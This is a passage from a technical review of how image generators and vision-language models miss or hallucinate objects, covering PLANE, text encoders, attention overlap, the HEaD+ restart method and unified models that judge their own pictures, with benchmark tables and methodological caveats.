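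PLANE lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 23.4% to 20.3% and raised its coverage from 53.0% to 54.1%. In a check with a smaller model, Vary Toy, the judge agreed with people on 83.7% of statements. People's own ratings also showed PLANE lowering that model's hallucination rate, from 34.0% to 30.7%. GIFT's pictures come from the same collection as many of the training captions, which may have helped.

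One experiment kept the same captions but changed the structure, training a single expert on all three types. The table shows Vary Toy's scores on four parts of MME, each out of 200.

| Version | Existence | Count | Position | Colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 176.3 | 86.0 | 84.3 | 87.0 | 433.7 |
| One expert trained on all captions | 165.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 103.9 | 445.6 |
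| Relation expert only | 179.0 | 97.7 | 88.7 | 102.7 | 468.0 |
| Three experts, features averaged | 180.7 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 106.0 | 463.0 |
| Three experts with the gate | 183.7 | 99.0 | 85.7 | 103.0 | 471.3 |

Three experts with the gate beat the single expert by almost 26 points, so the captions alone don't explain PLANE's result. But the whole advantage came from the existence and counting scores. The single expert did slightly better on position and colour, which the relation and attribute experts should have improved. The relation expert alone came within about three points of the full system and raised the colour score by almost 16 points. The experts therefore seem less specialised than their names suggest, and two of them may add little.

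### What a stronger text encoder can fix

An image generator can lose information from the prompt when it converts the text into vectors, before it starts drawing. If the vectors for "a red cup and a blue plate" don't show which colour belongs to which object, the drawing network can't reliably give each object the right colour.

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) describes an early comparison of text encoders in Imagen, Google's image generator. The researchers trained two diffusion models of the same size, one with CLIP's text encoder and one with T5-XXL, a large language model trained only on text. Raters judged that the T5 version followed the prompt better in all 11 categories tested.

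Replacing T5 with a decoder-only language model, in which each word's vector depends only on the words up to that point, can cause new problems. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Prompt Encoding* (2024) used question answering to check each adjective-noun pair in a prompt. A pair's position in the prompt made little difference with T5, but later pairs came out worse with decoder-only models.

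*DiT-Air* (2025) compared CLIP, T5 and language models as text encoders within one generator design. Text-only language models did better than multimodal ones, particularly on GenEval, and the final design combined a text-only model with CLIP. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a multimodal model instead, but its training differs in many other ways, so its quality doesn't refute the *DiT-Air* result. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) gives the same caution about comparing published generators in general, because their training data differ and are often proprietary.

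A text encoder also can't ensure that the drawing network uses the information it supplies. The hindsight twins of Li and colleagues made Qwen-Image-2512 much more accurate on attributes but hardly any better on positions. The researchers trained LoRA matrices in the drawing network and apparently left the text encoder, Qwen2.5-VL, unchanged. If so, the encoder's vectors already contained much of the attribute information that the drawing network had failed to use.

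### Attention and missing objects

A generator's cross-attention layers calculate how strongly each region of the picture depends on each word of the prompt. The values for one word form its attention map. *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (Marioriyad, 2024) considers three reasons why a requested object might not appear: its map is too weak, is too spread out, or overlaps too much with another object's map.

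Marioriyad suggests that words in a prompt compete for the same regions of the image. For example, if "monkey" and "parrot" both have their strongest attention on one branch, the generator may draw only one animal there. Adjusting the attention maps during generation to reduce this overlap was highly effective, and new training data can't explain the improvement because the generator was already trained. This doesn't prove that overlap causes most omissions. Overlap between words also can't directly explain why "four brown monkeys" produces three, because all four monkeys share one word.

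### Restarting a run that is about to fail

Attention maps can also show that a run is going wrong before it finishes. Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, use them to decide whether to restart with different random noise. Their system, HEaD+, leaves the generator's weights alone and works as follows:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt.
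2. At a chosen step, a program saves each object's attention map and forecasts the finished picture by removing all the remaining noise at once.
3. A small network uses the map, the forecast and the object's name to predict whether each object will appear.
4. If it predicts that any object will be missing, the generator starts again.

For a flow model, the forecast in step 2 would be x̂₀ = x_σ − σ·v, where v is the predicted direction from the picture to the noise. An early check saves more time but misses more failing runs, because the forecast is still blurry. After 5 of 50 sampling steps, the network caught 50% of failing runs and saved an estimated 38% of the time needed to get a complete picture. After 25 steps, it caught 77% but saved only 14%.

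Restarting can work because the result depends heavily on the starting noise. When a prompt asked for four objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew all of them in only 27% of attempts, but 80% of prompts succeeded at least once in 11 attempts. If every attempt had the same 27% chance, about 97% of prompts would have succeeded at least once. Some prompts must therefore be much harder than others, and restarting will do little for those.

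The table compares HEaD+ with two methods that act on attention. Attend-and-Excite strengthens attention to the most neglected object during generation, and TokenCompose fine-tunes the generator so that its attention maps match the objects' outlines. Each prompt named five objects.

| Method | At least three objects (%) | At least four (%) | All five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 50.7 | 11.7 | 0.9 |
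| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with HEaD+ | 65.0 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 65.1 | 28.0 | 6.0 |
| TokenCompose | 76.2 | 28.8 | 3.3 |
| TokenCompose with HEaD+ | 81.3 | 35.3 | 4.9 |
| PixArt-α | 83.2 | 42.8 | 8.8 |
| PixArt-α with HEaD+ | 89.2 | 51.7 | 12.7 |

HEaD+ helped all three generators, although Attend-and-Excite drew at least four of the five objects more often than Stable Diffusion with HEaD+ did. The comparison favours HEaD+ somewhat because it could restart up to five times, while the generators without it had one attempt. The same object detector labelled the network's training pictures and scored the results, so the network could have learned the detector's mistakes.

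TokenCompose changes the generator's weights through extra training, so its result doesn't separate the effect of better attention from the effect of the additional data. HEaD+ avoids this problem, but it only selects among pictures the generator can already draw. HEaD+ checks for missing objects and, optionally, simple positions, so it wouldn't stop a run that adds an unrequested object, such as a parrot.

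### Models that judge their own pictures

A unified model both generates images and answers questions about them, so it can check its own pictures. *UniCorn* (Han, Fang et al., 2026) used this ability to make training data without an outside model. BAGEL, an open unified model, wrote 5,000 prompts, generated eight pictures for each and scored them from 0 to 10. It then trained on the best pictures and on three tasks: describing a picture, scoring it, and turning a low-scoring picture into a better one.

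BAGEL's GenEval score rose from 78 to 82, and its score for numbers of objects on another benchmark, CompBench, rose from 70.4 to 83.5. Its score on MMVP, which tests answers about images, barely changed, going from 69.3 to 70.0. The three related tasks were needed to preserve this ability, since the MMVP score fell to 7.1 when the researchers trained BAGEL only to generate the best pictures.

Hao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Flow*, train both abilities together, starting only from written prompts. The model draws a picture, adds noise to it and predicts how to remove the noise under different conditions. The target for training the generator is

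g = (v_I − v₀) + α·(v_IPQ − v_IP)

where I is the picture, P is the prompt, Q is an instruction to repair flaws, and v₀ is the prediction with no condition. Subtracting v_IP from v_IPQ isolates the effect of the repair instruction, much as hindsight twins isolate a correction. For the answering side, the model describes its picture, draws a new one from the description, and repeats the process once. It learns to give consistent true-or-false judgements about all three pictures, while an unrelated picture discourages it from giving the same judgements about everything.

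| Model | GenEval, before | GenEval, after | POPE accuracy, before (%) | POPE accuracy, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 84.3 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Show-o2 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| OpenUni | 56.4 | 61.9 | not reported | not reported |

Image generation improved in all three models, but accuracy on POPE hardly changed. BAGEL's accuracy rose more on HallusionBench, from 51.8% to 59.4%. Show-o2 is a much smaller model but started at 82.0% on the same benchmark, so the two models' scores may not be comparable.

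The GenEval gains also warrant caution. Before the additional training, BAGEL scored 84.3 in this study and 78 in *UniCorn*, a gap larger than the gain from either method. GenEval's detector also tends to score BAGEL too low.

Neither study shows that the improvement comes from combining the two abilities in one model. Showing this would require training a separate generator and judge on the same examples. Han and colleagues instead kept BAGEL's structure and changed the source of the data, using the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B to help construct it. This stronger outside model made little difference to the scores, which were 74.4 compared with 73.8 on the prompt-following benchmark TIIF, and 54 compared with 55 on WISE, which tests knowledge.

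The main risk is that one model has the same blind spots when drawing and judging pictures. If the prompt asks for four monkeys and the model draws three but counts four, it will accept the picture and train on it. Both methods also use the original prompt as the correct description of a generated picture. *UniCorn* does so only for the highest-scoring picture, but if all eight pictures show three monkeys, the model still learns to describe three monkeys as "four brown monkeys". Checking for consistency across redrawn pictures doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake each time.

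*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) gives examples of a similar problem with captions. DeepSeek-VL2 described a bow as a blowgun, then scored its own caption 0.940, well above its average. Most other models scored that caption below their own averages. A judge that combined several models was significantly less generous than the individual models were to their own captions. These results make it more plausible that unified models overrate their own pictures, though they don't show it directly.

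*UniCorn*'s benchmark, UniCycle, can reward this kind of mistake. The model draws a picture from a prompt and then answers questions about it, and an outside language model compares the answers with the prompt. If the prompt asks for four monkeys, a model that draws three and answers "four" would get credit for the count. The version of BAGEL trained on its own data scored 46.5 on UniCycle, compared with 40.0 for the version trained with Qwen3-VL's help. Han and colleagues interpret this as better coordination between drawing and understanding, but shared mistakes could produce the same result. An independent model could answer the questions from the same pictures, which would help distinguish the two explanations.
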